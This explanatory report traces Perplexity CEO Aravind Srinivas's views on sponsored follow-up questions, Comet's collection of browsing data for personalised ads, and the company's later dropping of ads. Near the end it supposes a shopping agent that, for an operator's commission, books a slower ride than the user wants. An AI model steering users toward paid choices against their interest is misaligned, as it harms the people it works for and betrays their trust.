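# Aravind Srinivas on Advertising, User Data and Privacy in Perplexity and Comet

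## Why did Srinivas first want advertising in an answer engine?

Aravind Srinivas is the chief executive of Perplexity, which he founded in August 2022 with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski. He previously earned an engineering degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, then worked at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Perplexity's main product is an answer engine, an AI search product that writes a direct answer with cited sources instead of listing links. In 2025 the company added Comet, a web browser built on Google's open-source Chromium, with an AI assistant that can read pages and act on them.

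Perplexity first made its money from $20-a-month subscriptions, while most of its users paid nothing. In November 2024 it also began selling ads, which it called sponsored follow-up questions. These were labelled suggestions of what to ask next, shown beside an answer. Perplexity later dropped the ads. Srinivas's reasons for wanting them start from how an answer engine works.

In June 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, Srinivas described how Perplexity answers a question. It runs a conventional search and extracts the relevant paragraphs from the results. It then passes them to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and instructs it to write a concise answer that cites a source for every sentence. Related questions appear below the answer for users who want to go further.

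Advertisers on Google bid for the words people search for. A winning bid puts the advertiser's link near the top of the results, and the advertiser pays when someone clicks it. A user who already has a complete answer has less reason to click, so a sponsored link beside a good answer would be a poor product to sell. In January 2025, Srinivas acknowledged to Pastor, in *‘On Google, You Get Links. On Perplexity, You Get Answers’*, that users click through from Perplexity's answers less often than from traditional search results.

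Srinivas also thought that link ads made search worse. He told Fridman that Perplexity's first employee had asked about health insurance, a subject none of the founders understood. He said Google was little help because insurers spend heavily on search ads, so it has "no incentive to give you clear answers". The founders asked a chatbot instead, found that it made things up, and decided to use citations to fix this.

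### The case Srinivas made in 2024

None of this committed him to advertising, and at first he didn't know what an ad in an answer engine would be. In an early interview, Foundation Capital's *How Perplexity.ai Is Pioneering The Future Of Search*, he said he was still trying to work out what a "sponsored citation" would mean. He compared it to academic journals that publish anyone who pays and have a worse reputation for it. The comparison rules out the most obvious place for an ad, among the sources, because readers would lose their reason to trust the answer if sponsors could buy their way in.

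By April 2024 Perplexity planned to sell ads, although its About page still promised search "free from the influence of advertising-driven models", as Goodwin pointed out in *Perplexity plans to sell ads*. Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, said that advertising had always been part of the plan. Srinivas told Wired that "ads are not evil" and that generative AI would improve targeting. At the time he wanted to help advertisers understand who was searching, so that they could bid for the most valuable traffic. When asked about an ad-supported version at a Jefferies investor conference that year, he answered "Definitely", according to Jefferies' *Taking on Google*. He added that he would accept lower margins than Google's as long as the company made a profit.

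Shevelenko gave the fullest account of the format that spring in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024). He said Perplexity would make money from its free users by placing ads among the related questions. Someone researching handbags might see a question, suggested by Chanel, about why the brand has such enduring appeal. The answer would be the same as if the user had asked the question unprompted.

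Shevelenko supported the idea by saying that 40% of questions had a follow-up. Goodwin, relaying an interview in Adweek, wrote instead that related questions made up 40% of all queries. The difference matters to advertisers because people also type their own follow-ups, so only Goodwin's version would show that users choose the questions Perplexity suggests. When an interviewer later asked Srinivas whether enough people clicked on the suggested questions, he gave no number and said only that the share was significant enough to bet on.

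His own argument to Fridman in June was mostly about competition. He said Google earns so much from links that it has no interest in promoting ads that earn less or discourage clicking, while a small company can survive on the lower margin. He quoted Jeff Bezos's line "your margin is my opportunity" and said Amazon moved into cloud computing before Google because cloud margins were attractive compared with retail but not with search ads. Perplexity had subscription revenue and was "not as desperate" for ads, and he thought a mix of the two, as at Netflix, might be the best model.

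This explains why Google might leave the field open, but not whether an ad could appear in an answer engine without harming it. When Fridman asked about that, Srinivas was more tentative. He said it was possible but would take many experiments, and that the key was to avoid losing users' trust. He admired Instagram's ads for being so relevant that they hardly look like ads, and said a good one "shouldn't feel like you even see an ad". That is an odd ideal for a company worried about trust, since people can't be skeptical of an ad they don't notice.

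That kind of relevance usually requires data about the user. When asked in June 2024 about memory and personalization (storing facts about a user and using them to shape answers), Srinivas said that location, gender, the sites a person usually visits and a rough sense of their interests would give most of the benefit. He said access to "every single activity you've done" would be "an overkill". He was talking about improving answers, and hadn't yet proposed using browsing data for ads.

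In October he told Jim Rutt, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 265*, that Perplexity planned to run ads. Rutt, who loathes advertising, urged him to always keep an ad-free paid tier and warned that ad revenue could corrupt a company like his. Srinivas agreed with both points. Three months later he told Pastor that he wanted to "monetize both the free users and the paid users" without lowering quality. He may have meant ads for one group and subscriptions for the other, but the statement is looser than what he had agreed to with Rutt.

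Srinivas gave his clearest explanation of the ad format shortly before the launch, in Creator Economy's *Inside How Perplexity is Disrupting Google Search*. He argued that the root problem with search ads is that they are links. Search results are ranked, and a sponsored link has to corrupt the ranking somewhere. Ads at the bottom get few clicks, so a company under pressure to grow moves them to the top. Perplexity would instead make the ad a question below the answer. A user who asked about running shoes would first get an unbiased comparison, then a sponsored question such as "What makes On shoes comfortable?" The brand could then complete a sale inside Perplexity, through answers that draw on its product catalogue. Srinivas added that this was "just our hypothesis."

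### How the November 2024 programme worked

Perplexity began showing the ads to users in the United States that November. The first partners were Indeed, a job-search site, the grocer Whole Foods Market, and two advertising agencies, Universal McCann and PMG. Take a user who is looking for work:

1. The user asks Perplexity how to find a new job.
2. Perplexity searches the web and writes an answer with citations. Sponsors have no part in this step.
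3. Follow-up questions appear beside the answer. One carries the label "sponsored" and reads: "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?"
4. If the user clicks on it, Perplexity's system writes the reply in the usual way. Indeed neither writes nor edits it.
5. Indeed pays a fee for every thousand times users see the question, whether or not they click.

The wording in step 3 comes from The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions*. McKay's *Perplexity Begins Experimenting With Ads* gave the same question with LinkedIn in place of Indeed, though LinkedIn was not among the partners Perplexity announced. The brand did not necessarily write the question, since The Keyword's *Perplexity tests ‘sponsored follow-up question’ ads* reported that, according to the company, the sponsored questions were AI-generated prompts.

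Charging by views weakens the pressure that Srinivas had blamed for spoiling Google, because Perplexity still gets paid for an ad at the bottom of the page that few people click. The advertiser is also paying for the user to read the question, which is relevant to the discussion of bias below.

Perplexity's main reason, according to its blog post *Why we're experimenting with advertising*, was to fund payments to publishers. In July 2024 the company had promised to share revenue with publications whose pages its answers draw on, and the post said that "subscriptions alone do not generate enough revenue" to sustain this (quoted in Goodwin, *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*). A partner such as Time or Der Spiegel earned a percentage of the ad revenue whenever Perplexity cited one of its pages alongside a sponsored question, and double if Perplexity cited two.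 The timing gave the argument some force, since the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post had sued Perplexity for copyright infringement in October. According to Digital Journal, Srinivas responded that he would "love to have a commercial contract". But paying publishers was more the company's reason for advertising than his, as he had based his case on margins and the user's experience when speaking to Fridman and Creator Economy.

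The second reason in the post was that companies already try to manipulate AI answers to get themselves mentioned, much as they try to climb Google's rankings. Perplexity said it would rather offer brands an open way to advertise than have them tamper with answers, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands*.

Perplexity made two promises when it introduced the ads, and said both would hold even if the format changed. The first was that advertising would not alter its commitment to "direct and unbiased answers". Press reports two months earlier had suggested a weaker commitment. MediaPost's *Perplexity In Talks With Brands To Change AI Search Advertising* cited a September Financial Times report that the answer to a sponsored question would be "approved by the advertiser". Pixel Envy's *Perplexity Is Pitching Companies on Advertising Opportunities*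 quotes a pitch to advertisers, obtained by Digiday, that also offered sponsored videos and "branded explanatory text" above the related questions. Either Perplexity considered giving sponsors a say over answers and dropped the idea, or the Financial Times had the detail wrong. Shevelenko's assurance in May that a sponsored question would get the ordinary answer makes the second explanation plausible.

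The other promise concerned user data. MediaPost reported the company as saying that it had "no plans" to share personal information with advertisers, while McKay reported it as saying that it would not. The first version is weaker, because a company can change its plans without breaking its word. Both versions cover only sharing data with advertisers. Perplexity could still collect data itself and use it to choose which ads to show, a possibility that Srinivas raised the following April when he talked about Comet.

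### Can a sponsored question bias the user?

Even if Perplexity kept its first promise and no sponsor ever altered an answer, the sponsor would still have paid to influence what the user asks, and the question strongly affects what an honest answer contains. "What makes On shoes comfortable?" presupposes that they are. An accurate, well-sourced reply will describe the cushioning and the fit. The question gives it no particular reason to mention that another brand is cheaper or lasts longer.

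AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity’s Nascent But Growing Ads Business* describes a clearer, live example from spring 2025. After a search for "What is the best ice cream?", the sponsored follow-up was "Does Whole Foods Market carry freshly made desserts, cookies, and sweets?" Perplexity answered it by outlining the shop's desserts, with Reddit as the source. Taz Patel, then Perplexity's head of advertising, said that advertising did not influence the response to the user's original question "in any way". That may well be true, but hardly anyone who had asked which ice cream was best would have thought to ask next what desserts one grocer stocks.

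Srinivas's account of suggested questions strengthens the worry. He said on Fridman's podcast that Perplexity's biggest enemy was that people are not naturally good at asking questions, and that the suggestions were there to help. A paid suggestion is most likely to steer people who need help deciding what to ask. He also told Creator Economy that related questions inspire follow-ups even when users don't click on them. If so, a sponsored question can influence users who only read it, and advertisers pay for the question to be read.

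In the format's defense, the label tells users that someone has paid. The ad comes after the answer, whereas a sponsored link on Google can come before any result the user wanted. The reply to a sponsored question can include criticism that no advertiser would put in its own copy. Someone also has to choose the unpaid suggestions, so users never had a neutral list. These points make the format milder than a sponsored link but not neutral, and Perplexity's promise of unbiased answers, read carefully, never covered the choice of questions. Measuring how far the ads influenced people would take an experiment comparing what users ask and buy with and without the sponsored question.

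Srinivas drew a similar line around shopping, and it was also incomplete. Perplexity launched product recommendations on November 18, 2024, within days of the ads. He told Del Rey (2024), in *Perplexity’s CEO says his AI search engine is becoming a shopping assistant*, that the company would take no commission on sales and that brands could not pay for a recommendation. Asked how the system ranked products, he said, "I think we don't understand it fully ourselves today." Yet Perplexity told retailers in a press release that they would have "increased chances" of a recommendation if they supplied product data through its free merchant programme. The company's stated reason was that better data helps the system judge quality and relevance, which is plausible, but merchants still gain an advantage by dealing with Perplexity.

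Srinivas told Del Rey that putting sponsored questions into shopping was "a natural choice for us to explore", since they could create demand and "fulfill it right there". A brand would pay for the question but could not buy the recommendation it led to. The unexplained ranking would pick the products, and the user could buy one without leaving the page.

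## What did Srinivas say about Comet, browsing data and personalized ads?

On April 23, 2025, Srinivas appeared on TBPN (2025), a daily technology show formerly called the Technology Brothers Podcast. Perplexity had been selling sponsored follow-up questions for five months, and he hoped to release Comet by mid-May. He was there to promote a voice assistant for the iPhone, and most of the 40-minute interview was about phones, AI models and shopping. Near the end, he talked about what Perplexity could learn from people's browsing and how it might use that information for ads. TechCrunch and then other outlets reported the remarks, and by the next day he was defending himself on X.

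### What he told the hosts

One of the hosts asked Srinivas how he thought about advertising in search, since so many AI companies charge a subscription instead. The host asked whether a search for the best corporate card would one day put Ramp, one of the show's sponsors, at the top if Ramp bid for the spot.

"Hopefully not," Srinivas said. He thought people liked AI products mainly because they offered something Google didn't. He then argued for subscriptions. His rough guess was that OpenAI was earning $7 billion or $10 billion a year, and he said people would pay more once AI could carry out tasks, because they would think of it as hiring somebody. Plenty of people already spend a lot on personal assistants, chiefs of staff, estate managers and nannies, and he thought an AI that did such work at a hundredth of the price would make the subscription market far bigger.

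Srinivas then turned to a kind of advertising he found promising, which depended on memory. He said that once an AI company understood someone deeply enough, that person would probably trust it to show them relevant ads, provided these were "super personalized and hyper optimized for that user". He said Instagram's figures showed that people spend less time there if it removes the ads, and he put this down to how personalized the ads are. He suggested that brands might pay an AI company a lot more if it could do the same.

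He said nobody had explored this yet, and that a company would first have to "crack memory properly". This was one of the other reasons Perplexity wanted a browser: "we wanna get data even outside the app to better understand you". He said some of what people ask an AI is purely work-related, and that the things they buy, the hotels and restaurants they go to and the pages they spend time on would tell Perplexity much more about them. Perplexity planned to "use all the context to build a better user profile", and "maybe" it "could show some ads" in its Discover feed.

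Srinivas was more committed to some of these ideas than to others. Getting data from outside the app was one of several motives for a product his engineers were already building. He planned to use the data to build a user profile, but he described the ads only as a possibility, hedging twice in one sentence.

Srinivas named the Discover feed, Perplexity's stream of suggested stories, as a place where ads could appear. Earlier in the interview, he had said that he wanted to match its stories to each user's interests, let users publish to it and promote the posts that people engaged with, as TikTok does. An ad there would appear between stories, much as it does on Instagram, and would not change Perplexity's answers. He could therefore reject a paid place for Ramp and like the idea of personalized ads without contradicting himself.

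### Why browsing is worth more than prompts

Someone using Perplexity at work might ask it to explain a tax rule or summarize a competitor's annual report. Those prompts reveal the person's occupation and perhaps a current project, but thousands of people in similar jobs would ask much the same. In a week of browsing, the same person might book a family hotel room near a beach, order from a pharmacy and spend an hour comparing used cars. From this, a company could guess the person's budget and that they have children, are possibly ill and will soon make a large purchase. Orders and bookings are also better evidence than questions because people have spent money on them.

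User profiles can make ad views worth more to advertisers. Suppose a hotel makes $100 on each booking. If one in 4,000 people who see its ad books a room, a thousand views are worth $25 to the hotel. If a profile lets it show the ad only to people planning a trip to its town, and one in 500 of them books, a thousand views are worth $200. Perplexity charged advertisers by the view, so it could have raised its prices. PPC Land's *Perplexity's browser strategy mirrors Big Tech's data collection playbook* cites Adweek's reporting that Perplexity already expected to charge more than $50 per thousand views.

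Srinivas said only that *some* prompts were purely work-related. Others can be as revealing as a purchase. Earlier in the interview, the host had imagined sharing interesting searches with friends, but not the whole list, "because maybe I'm asking about a health care issue".

### The press and the comparison with Google

Srinivas responded on X to a TechCrunch headline that Perplexity's browser "will track everything users do online to sell hyper personalized ads". The reporter, Julie Bort, wrote that Perplexity "apparently wants to be Google".

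Srinivas gave the interview while a federal court was considering whether to make Google sell Chrome, after a judge had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, was testifying in the case that day. He thought Perplexity could run Chrome at its current scale, according to Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data*. Srinivas told TBPN that he opposed breaking Google up because this would only transfer the monopoly to someone else, and he praised Google for maintaining Chromium. He complained about the terms that push phone makers to keep Google's assistant as the default. He had no objection to Google's use of browsing data, and Engadget pointed out that Chrome had taken a similar approach.

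Bort's comparison is fair about data, since Perplexity would have a search product, a browser and a profile that draws on both. It is weaker about ads, because Srinivas had just said he hoped never to sell the top spot in an answer, whereas Google sells the top spot in its results. Bort also mentioned Meta, which uses code embedded in other companies' websites to gather data even on people without a Facebook or Instagram account. Ads on Instagram, Srinivas's favorite example, are relevant partly because Meta can see what people do elsewhere on the web, and Comet would give Perplexity a similar view of its own users.

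Futurism made claims that the transcript doesn't support. It wrote that Perplexity's goal was "tracking users harder than any web browser has ever tracked before", which Srinivas never said. It also took "outside the app" to mean tracking people who don't use Perplexity, although his examples were all things a Comet user might do in the browser.

Futurism had stronger evidence in Perplexity's privacy policy, which at the time allowed the company to disclose personal information to advertisers and other third parties, although Perplexity had told the press in November that it had no plans to share such information with advertisers. The policy also stated that Perplexity did not "sell" or "share" personal information as California law defines those words. Futurism doubted that Comet could profit from ads unless this statement changed. But the California definitions concern passing data to other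 companies, so Perplexity could keep its user profiles to itself and charge advertisers to reach matching users without changing the statement.

Other critics were struck by how openly Srinivas had talked. BGR's *Perplexity's CEO Wants Its New Browser To Learn Everything About You* called the admission unusually candid. Danny Bradbury, writing for the security company Malwarebytes in *What privacy?* (2025), found it almost refreshing, since people could now make an informed decision. Bradbury also searched the podcast for the word "privacy" and found that nobody had used it. Pixel Envy's *The Carelessness of Perplexity* acknowledged that perhaps none of this would happen, but argued that weak American privacy law lets any company try it and that governments have to fix the problem.

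Most of these critics were journalists and bloggers. Privacy organizations objected to a closely related practice that October, after Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize ads. In a letter on the website of the privacy group EPIC (2025), 36 organizations called such conversations "deeply sensitive data" and urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice. Srinivas thought that browsing revealed even more than conversations did, so their objection would apply more strongly to his plan.

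Yash Vekaria and colleagues in Zubair Shafiq's lab at UC Davis audited how nine AI assistants that run as browser extensions, including Perplexity's, track people. In August 2025, they warned that such tools can pose a significant threat to privacy. Their audit did not cover Comet.

### His reply, checked against the transcript

Srinivas responded to TechCrunch on April 24, calling its story a "low effort clickbait article that takes things out of context". He wrote that the hosts had asked him "a hypothetical question about how ads could play out in AI products", and that the core point of the scenario he described was that memory and personalization had to be solved first. The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity CEO, Aravind Srinivas clarifies on reports* paraphrased the rest of the post as saying that a fully functional assistant needs memory and personalization with or without ads. It added that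 every user would be able to decline personalization, and even have no ads at all, and would decide how to trade usefulness against privacy.

Beebom's *Perplexity’s Upcoming Browser Plans to Track Your Entire Digital Life* reported that Srinivas also described three options: no memory, memory without ads, and memory with ads. He ruled out memory with ads for the foreseeable future and said Perplexity would focus on memory without ads.

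His complaint about context is partly right. He said "maybe", but the TechCrunch headline presented the idea as the browser's purpose. It also didn't mention that he preferred subscriptions or had rejected paid placement in answers. Engadget's headline, with its "in part", was closer to what he said. But Bort quoted the "maybe" in the story, and "everything users do online" is close to "all the context".

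The headlines also left out a use of data he had discussed a few minutes earlier. He hoped to collect the tasks people gave to Comet's AI agent, including the ones it failed at, and use them to train Perplexity's models. This had nothing to do with ads, and he was more definite about it than about the Discover feed.

His claim that the question was hypothetical was weaker. The host's question was hypothetical, but it was about paid placement in answers, and he had answered it in two words. He brought up the browser without being asked, and "we plan" is an odd way to describe a hypothetical scenario. Perplexity was also already selling ads in the form of sponsored questions. According to PPC Land, TurboTax began buying them too in May, including "Can TurboTax handle investment income?"

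The best part of his reply is the claim that an assistant needs memory whether or not it carries ads. He had made the same argument that week to Alex Heath of the Verge, without mentioning ads. He said ChatGPT has no information about what people buy on Amazon or how long they spend on different websites, and that the company with the most context would win at memory. He had also told Heath that a browser might be the best way to build agents, which need access to the sites where a user is already logged in. So he had reasons for building Comet that didn't depend on advertising. On TBPN, though, he had brought up memory as a requirement for ads, and a profile built for an assistant would be just as useful to an advertiser.

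An assistant's need for memory doesn't determine how much data Perplexity has to keep. Srinivas told Fridman in 2024 that access to everything a person did would be overkill. In July 2025, he said that Comet's agent would look at someone's Amazon orders only when a prompt called for it, and would not store the whole history on Perplexity's servers (Heath, 2025, *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app*). An assistant that works this way can be useful without the broad profile he described in April.

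The opt-out was new, as he hadn't mentioned one to the TBPN hosts. It was a welcome promise, but he didn't say whether declining personalization would stop Perplexity from collecting the data or only from using it, whether the setting would start on or off, or what would happen to data Perplexity already held. And if the company built profiles for "memory without ads", it would already have them if it later decided to personalize ads. When Comet came out in July, a BGR reviewer still wrote that the April remarks would be hard to forget until Perplexity had solid privacy policies.

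### Does relevance earn trust?

Srinivas defends personalized ads by arguing that people will trust a company whose ads are relevant to them. The heise online article *Perplexity wants to know more about you than Google* notes that Google and Meta have long defended their own advertising in much the same way.

Srinivas's evidence was the Instagram figures. If people do spend less time there without ads, that supports his view, because it suggests that good ads can be part of what people enjoy. But people can enjoy a feed without trusting the company that runs it, and many Instagram users think poorly of Meta. Trust matters more for an answer engine, because its users have to believe what it tells them, while people use Instagram mostly for entertainment. By 2026, Perplexity's own executives feared that ads might reduce trust in the product, according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads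 for enterprises, devices*.

Relevance can even damage trust. A relevant ad for baby clothes can show someone who has told nobody about a pregnancy how much the company has worked out. An ad can also match what a person needs and still mainly help the seller. If a profile shows that a traveler has missed the last train home, a hotel could offer them the right room at a very high price.

Perplexity also can't use well-chosen ads to persuade people to hand over their browsing data, because it needs the data before it can choose ads well. People have to trust the company first, or the company has to start collecting the data without asking.

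An opt-out lets the company collect data without asking, from when someone installs the browser until they find the setting and turn it off. A person who installs it on Monday, books a clinic appointment on Tuesday and turns off personalization on Friday has already revealed the appointment, which stays in their profile unless the company deletes it. If the company needs prior consent, it collects nothing until the person agrees, and nothing from people who never open the settings.

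Perplexity later described its approach as "privacy by default", which Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* called an important principle in EU data protection law. Under that principle, the protective setting applies unless the user changes it, which is a stronger commitment than the opt-out Srinivas promised in April. But according to *comet privacy*, a web post updated in June 2026, Comet was still sending users' browsing history to Perplexity without offering even an opt-out.

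Asking users first would also have tested Srinivas's premise that relevant ads earn trust. If he is right, a good share of users should agree once Perplexity explains what it wants to collect and why. An opt-out can't test this because it doesn't distinguish users who accept the data collection from those who never found the setting.

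## Why did Perplexity stop selling ads?

Comet came out in July 2025, and by late 2025 Perplexity had begun removing ads from its answer engine. Executives explained why in February 2026, telling reporters that ads could make people doubt Perplexity's answers. The press didn't name the executives, whose reasons differ from the ones Srinivas had given over the previous year.

### How Srinivas changed his mind

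Srinivas probably said in June 2024, five months before Perplexity showed its first ad, that advertising would become the company's core source of revenue "if we crack it". The Deep View recalled the remark after the announcement and placed it on a podcast "last year", which would mean 2025, when he was already arguing for subscriptions. But the episode page for 20VC's *Perplexity's Aravind Srinivas on Will Foundation Models Commoditise* (2024) lists among its topics why he thought advertising would be Perplexity's largest source of revenue, and why consumer subscriptions were "not a very good business" for it. According to a summary published under the same title, he admired Google's ad margins of about 80% but thought ads worked only at scale, and only for a company that could "crack relevance".

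Perplexity's subscription business did look small at the end of 2024. The company had just under 260,000 paying consumers and had taken in $34 million, including sales to businesses, as Mandaro and Muppidi reported in *What's Helping Perplexity's 60% Gross Profit Margin*.

By April 2025 Srinivas was telling TBPN that people would pay much more for AI that could carry out tasks. He wrote on Reddit that year that Perplexity had underestimated people's willingness to pay. Revenue growth has since supported his view. Executives put revenue at about $200 million a year in February 2026, and the page for 20VC's June interview, *Aravind Srinivas* (2026), puts it at well over $500 million, triple the level at the start of the year.

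His other reason was competition with Google. In an interview about the launch of Comet with Forward Future, an AI newsletter, he said, "If everybody has to do ads, Google's always going to keep winning." The newsletter headed that part of the conversation "No Plans for Ads", which may not be his wording. In 2024 he had drawn the opposite conclusion from Google's strength, expecting it to leave less profitable ads to smaller companies. That expectation was proving wrong by October 2025, when advertisers were using AI Mode, Google's own AI search, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results*.

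### What happens to ads when an agent does the shopping?

Srinivas also came to think that AI agents would undermine advertising aimed at people. On the Silicon Valley Girl podcast on September 26, 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Marina Mogilko asked him what would happen to businesses that survive on paid ads. He replied that a user could tell Comet to skip the ads, for instance when it went through a YouTube video on the user's behalf. He said Comet could also read what the user's favorite influencers had written, choose a product and buy it.

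Srinivas described a man he had met at a barber's in San Francisco who had spent three or four hours that day reading washing machine reviews and was more confused than when he began. Websites could show the man ads during those hours. If Comet reads the reviews in seconds instead, nobody sees the ads, and Google, YouTube and the review sites lose the human attention they sell.

Perplexity's own ad format had the same weakness. A sponsored follow-up question earns money because people read it beside an answer, but a user who has sent an agent to buy a washing machine may never look at the answer page.

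Srinivas advised businesses to build good products and get people to review them. He thought a company could pay for praise on Google Maps but could hardly do so on every platform, so an agent that read reviews from many sources would find the complaints. He may have underestimated how cheaply a company can now produce fake reviews. His argument also leaves open who will pay for honest reviews, since many of the people who write them earn their living from the ads that Comet would skip.

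Srinivas still did not expect advertising to disappear. "Advertisers might be trying to talk to the agent, not to you," he told Mogilko, and the agent would filter their messages. Suppose a user asks Comet to book a ride, and Uber, Lyft and a third app each send the agent an offer. The agent has data showing that this user prefers Uber, so a competitor might offer a free ride to win the customer. The company that runs the agent would charge the apps for the chance to compete and pass some of the money on to the user, "which Google never does." He thought margins would be lower than Google's, but that users would trust the agent more and stay longer, making each of them worth more.

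When Mogilko remarked that Perplexity was going to make money from this, Srinivas answered, "We haven't thought deeply about it." The idea was speculation rather than a plan, but it shows that he had given up on showing people ads without giving up on charging companies for access to those people.

Under the scheme, Perplexity could earn money from bookings that many users wouldn't want, a flaw Srinivas only partly dealt with. He compared the agent to someone on Mogilko's podcast team who hears about a good new microphone from its maker and passes the tip on. Mogilko would trust that person's judgment, but probably not if the maker had paid for the tip. For example, an Uber might cost $20 and arrive in three minutes, while a rival's car costs the same but arrives in twelve and comes with a $4 payment for the booking, which Perplexity splits with the user. The user would get $2 for waiting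 nine more minutes, which many people would refuse, but Perplexity would get its $2 only if the agent booked the slower car.

Srinivas said the model could work "as long as the agent is not getting manipulated", meaning by advertisers. But the company running the agent would also have a reason to bias its choices, as he had accused Google of doing with its rankings, and a user who never saw the competing offers would struggle to notice. Perplexity could remove this conflict of interest by passing the whole payment on to the user as a discount, but then it would keep none of the money.

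### From the hiring of an ad chief to the withdrawal

Perplexity's ad business was stalling while Srinivas was losing interest in ads. Taz Patel joined in December 2024 to build the business and left on August 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity advertising head departs nine months after appointment*. Ad buyers then said the company hardly answered them. Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity's ad business, the platform is at a crossroads* quotes one who said they had approached Patel almost four months earlier on behalf of three clients and never got a meeting. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communication, replied that nothing had changed and that the company had always meant to experiment slowly, over years, with a small group of advertisers.

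Perplexity's main public reason for selling ads had been to pay publishers. That August it also announced another way to pay them, a subscription called Comet Plus that gives participating publishers 80% of the subscription's revenue when their work brings in traffic or helps answer a question.

In October Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, told an audience at Advertising Week in New York that the company was not taking new advertisers. Existing ads kept running. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*, Chan said that the company did not want to overwhelm users with ads too quickly, and that Comet would not carry any, at least for now. This did not rule out ads in the Discover feed, where Srinivas had suggested in April that they might appear.

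Perplexity removed its remaining ads in late 2025 and confirmed the decision to reporters on February 16, 2026. Most accounts of the briefing rely on the Financial Times, which quoted an executive as saying that users will keep paying only if they believe they are getting the best possible answer, and that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything". Another remark was that Perplexity is "in the accuracy business". *Perplexity Ditches Ads, Targets CEOs, Doctors* (Gairola, 2026) cited Business Insider's report that the company would now focus more on revenue and try to attract well-paid professionals, including people in finance.

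The executives did not rule out a return. The same executive said ads were not worth focusing on "right now", and the Financial Times reported that the company might revisit them or might "never ever need to do ads", according to Goodwin in *Perplexity stops testing advertising*. The Deep View reported that Perplexity is keeping its free tier and intends to fund it through partnerships with device makers. Ads were originally supposed to pay for users who don't subscribe.

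### Lost trust or weak sales?

The ads earned almost nothing. Dwyer told Digiday that they made up less than 0.01% of Perplexity's "nine-figure revenues", which would be under $20,000 on revenue of $200 million a year. According to Influencer Marketing Hub's *Perplexity's Ad Pause Exposes the Challenges of Monetizing Generative Search*, The Information had reported about $20,000 in ad revenue for 2024, when the ads ran for only a few weeks.

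Perplexity reportedly expected to charge $50 per thousand views, a rate at which $20,000 buys 400,000 views. Srinivas said the company handled 780 million queries in May 2025. Either very few people saw a sponsored question or advertisers paid far less than Perplexity had expected.

Perplexity sold little advertising partly by choice and partly because it was bad at selling it, so its low sales don't show that advertisers weren't interested. Dwyer said Perplexity had admitted fewer than 0.5% of those who asked to advertise. Asking didn't commit them to buying, and some might have lost interest on seeing the product. Two buyers told Adweek that Perplexity lacked the tools to measure how many people clicked on an ad or what the spending brought in, measurements that advertisers expect from Google.

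The small numbers also weaken the explanation based on trust. If hardly anyone saw the ads, Perplexity can't have learned much about how they affected people. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine* paraphrased the executive as saying that ads had made users question every answer, but in the Financial Times the executive only predicted that a user "would" start doubting.

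It's a reasonable prediction, though. In an Ipsos survey cited in EMARKETER's *Perplexity's retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models*, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, and under a quarter said the opposite. But the survey covers opinions of ads in general, so it doesn't show how people would react to a labelled question that appears after the answer. Many would presumably say something similar about Google and still use it.

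*GenAI Advertising* (2024), an experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, came closer to measuring behavior. They gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled personalized ads in its answers, or with labelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

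Perplexity never hid ads inside its answers, so the experiment can't show that sponsored questions did the same damage. Its findings do apply to Srinivas's 2024 ideal of an ad so relevant that people hardly notice it. Participants liked the answers best when they didn't notice the ads, but felt manipulated when they found out. Labeling ads prevents that discovery, but it also means every user can see that someone is paying, and the executive expected users to start doubting once they knew that.

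The Media Leader's *Will AI companies embrace ad models?* cites a New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher. Hitzig argues that ads create incentives that can change a system over time, even if they don't affect its answers at first. Perplexity's executives talked about whether users would believe its answers, but Hitzig worries that a company that depends on ads may stop deserving that belief.

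The two explanations, weak ad sales and concern about trust, fit together. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays $240 a year, so $20,000 in ad revenue is worth about as much as 83 subscribers for a year. If the ads put off even 100 people who would otherwise have paid for a year, Perplexity lost money on them. A small risk to trust was enough to outweigh so little income, so Perplexity didn't need proof that ads damaged trust. It gave up little revenue by dropping them, whereas a company earning a billion dollars from ads might have kept them despite the same concern.

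The announcement was also good publicity. OpenAI had just started showing ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots with ads. EMARKETER cites data from the bank BNP Paribas showing that daily users of Anthropic's Claude rose 11% after the game. The Decoder called the timing of Perplexity's announcement partly a marketing move, and compared it with the company's earlier offers to buy TikTok and Chrome.

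Srinivas seems to have moved on from ads. The topics 20VC lists for the June 2026 interview include why agents will become bigger than Google Search, but none is about ads. By then, Perplexity had launched Computer, an agent that shops and sends emails for its users. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Max subscribers get 10,000 credits a month for such work. This is close to the paid assistant Srinivas described on TBPN.

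### What other AI companies decided

OpenAI began its test in the United States with adults on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, not let them influence those answers, and not share users' data with advertisers. Perplexity had made much the same promises in 2024 and later decided they weren't enough to prevent users' doubts. Google sells ads in AI Mode, but in early 2026 it disputed reports that it would also put them in its Gemini chatbot that year. Anthropic has committed to keeping ads out of Claude, saying they would be out of place in conversations that are often sensitive. But it plans to let Claude make purchases when a user asks, so it will face the question Srinivas raised about whose offers an agent considers.

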